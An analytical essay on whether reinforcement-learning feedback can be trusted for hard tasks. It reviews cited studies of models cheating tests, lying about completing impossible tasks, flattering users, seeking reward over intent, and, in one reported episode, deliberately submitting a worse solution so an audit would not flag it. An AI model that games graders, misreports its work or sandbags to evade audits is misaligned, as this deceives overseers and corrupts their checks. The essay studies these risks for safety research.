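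Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Physicists were able to correct this error because later experiments exposed it. Developers who wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe may not get the chance to correct their mistake, because they may discover it only after releasing the model.

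Both sides agree that AI help can make hard tasks easier to judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* says that splitting up a task is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but considers it an open question how often this is true of alignment research. The evidence supports Leike on flaws that people can recognise once someone points them out, but there is little evidence that people can reliably judge what the research as a whole implies, even with help.

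### How models change the errors they meet

Reviewers' error rate, measured before training, can quickly go out of date. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious mistakes but only 10% of subtle ones, and 90% of a model's mistakes are obvious. The reviewers then catch 82% of all its mistakes. Half of the mistakes they miss are obvious and half are subtle. If the model's next mistakes resemble those that got through, reviewers will catch only 50% of them, and after another round only 18%. The reviewers are as good as before, but more of the model's mistakes are now subtle.

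OpenAI had a public failure of this type in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too flattering. OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, but it withdrew the update a few days after release. The company blamed the flattery partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Stable test scores can hide such changes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, studies models in four controlled environments. It reports that models learned to behave safely only in situations that resembled tests, to exaggerate their confidence in an answer, and to manipulate a score that they could edit. In some cases, the normal performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

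Frontier models take shortcuts too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites the companies' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but a task with a broken test can also be impossible to solve honestly, and the audits suggest that such tasks are common.

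Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic uses in production. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the study. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but not when it worked as an agent. Because the researchers had told the model about the cheats, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover them in ordinary training.

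### Whether models learn to please the grader

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever earns reward behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things, so no one can tell them apart from the training record alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish them by changing what the model believes about its grader.

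Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and company leaders who value honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers put both copies in the same situation and measured how differently they behaved. They used training rather than putting the claims in the prompt because a model might not believe claims in a prompt or might recognise them as a test.

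In one situation, the model had promised its supervisor it would be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The models were checkpoints from a capabilities-only training run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
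|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also sided with the grader more as training progressed. The corresponding difference changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more sensitive to everything it read. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

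Højmark and colleagues also cite an episode from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained access to the right answers without permission, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An audit that checks only for implausibly good results would miss this.

The o3 results may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. This course project tested only one model, so it doesn't refute the o3 results, but it suggests that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would get. That training might remove the tendency, or it might only teach the model what graders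 want in safety tests.

### Traits that spread although nobody rewards them

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait even if the feedback contains no errors. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and 60% of the confident answers are right, compared with 50% of the others. A perfect checker accepts exactly the right ones. If the model learns to imitate the accepted answers, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to

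0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55 = 54.5%.

If the pass rates stayed the same for ten rounds, it would rise to 86%. The checker did not evaluate tone, and sounding confident did not make any answer right.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in average trait = covariance of trait and success / average success.

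In the example, dividing the covariance of 0.025 by the average success of 0.55 gives the same rise of 4.5 percentage points. Estimates from the paper's version of the equation closely matched what happened in language models trained with GRPO.

Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a related framework in December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start extremely rare and still dominate after training if the environments were varied enough.

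If 1,000 training steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets reinforced in at most 10 steps, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. But a habit of working out what the *user* wants is just as general, so variety alone doesn't favour pleasing the grader over pleasing the user. Whether training favours pleasing the grader depends on how often the grader is wrong, because only the grader-pleasing habit succeeds in those cases.

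Good traits can spread too. In a 2026 experiment, OpenAI mixed a small amount of data that rewards beneficial traits into a broader reinforcement learning run. The model became more truthful, more transparent and more open to correction. It also did better on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception, even when the added data came from a single domain. Further training meant to make the model harmful was less effective than usual. Developers therefore have some influence over which traits spread, although the evidence comes from tests that a reward-seeking model could also pass.

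### Whether developers limit optimisation

Developers have more control over this assumption than over the others, because they can choose to stop training early or to select less strongly. Commercial incentives discourage both. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to become more common because leading companies are continuing to scale up reinforcement learning massively.

SWE-Bench Pro scores show how quickly optimisation can exhaust the sound tasks in a set. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of those, even if it passed every sound task. It may have done so by guessing unstated requirements, remembering the original fixes or submitting incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted. A company that trained a model on similar tasks past a 70% pass rate would inevitably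 reward some of this behaviour.

### A verdict for three kinds of task

| Assumption | Formally checkable tasks | Tasks with partial tests | Tasks judged by people or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are few | Plausible for proofs, less certain for the statements | Doubtful without an audit | Implausible for hard tasks |
| Errors have a known form | Hardly needed | Implausible as a fixed error rate, though developers can list and repair particular flaws | Implausible for hard tasks |
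| Errors are independent | Hardly needed | False, because a test repeats its mistakes | Implausible for AI judges, doubtful for people |
| Some data is trusted | Plausible, if people read the statements | Plausible for a sample, at a high cost | Plausible only where experts can settle the answer |
| People can check single steps | True, and a computer does it | Plausible for reported bugs, not for the absence of bugs | Unproven |
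| Optimisation is limited | Hardly needed | Possible, but companies have reasons not to | Possible, but companies have reasons not to |

For formally checkable tasks, the reliability of the feedback depends almost entirely on whether the formal statement correctly expresses the intended problem. Optimisation is comparatively safe because a model can't improve its score with a wrong proof. But if the model can choose among problems, it could learn to seek out badly written statements.

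For tasks with partial tests, the best option is probably to combine regular audits with limited optimisation. If a careful audit of 300 randomly chosen accepted answers finds none that are wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong. That figure applies only to the model that wrote those answers, so the developer needs a new sample after more training. The developer also learns little from the audit about rare situations, such as a prompt with a hidden trigger.

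None of the six assumptions is currently safe to rely on for hard tasks that people or models judge. Developers can test their methods on questions whose answers they know. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, or tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Success on such tasks would be good evidence that the methods work on questions of similar difficulty. Extending that conclusion to questions that no expert can settle also requires assuming that the judges and the model don't start making different mistakes when the questions get harder.
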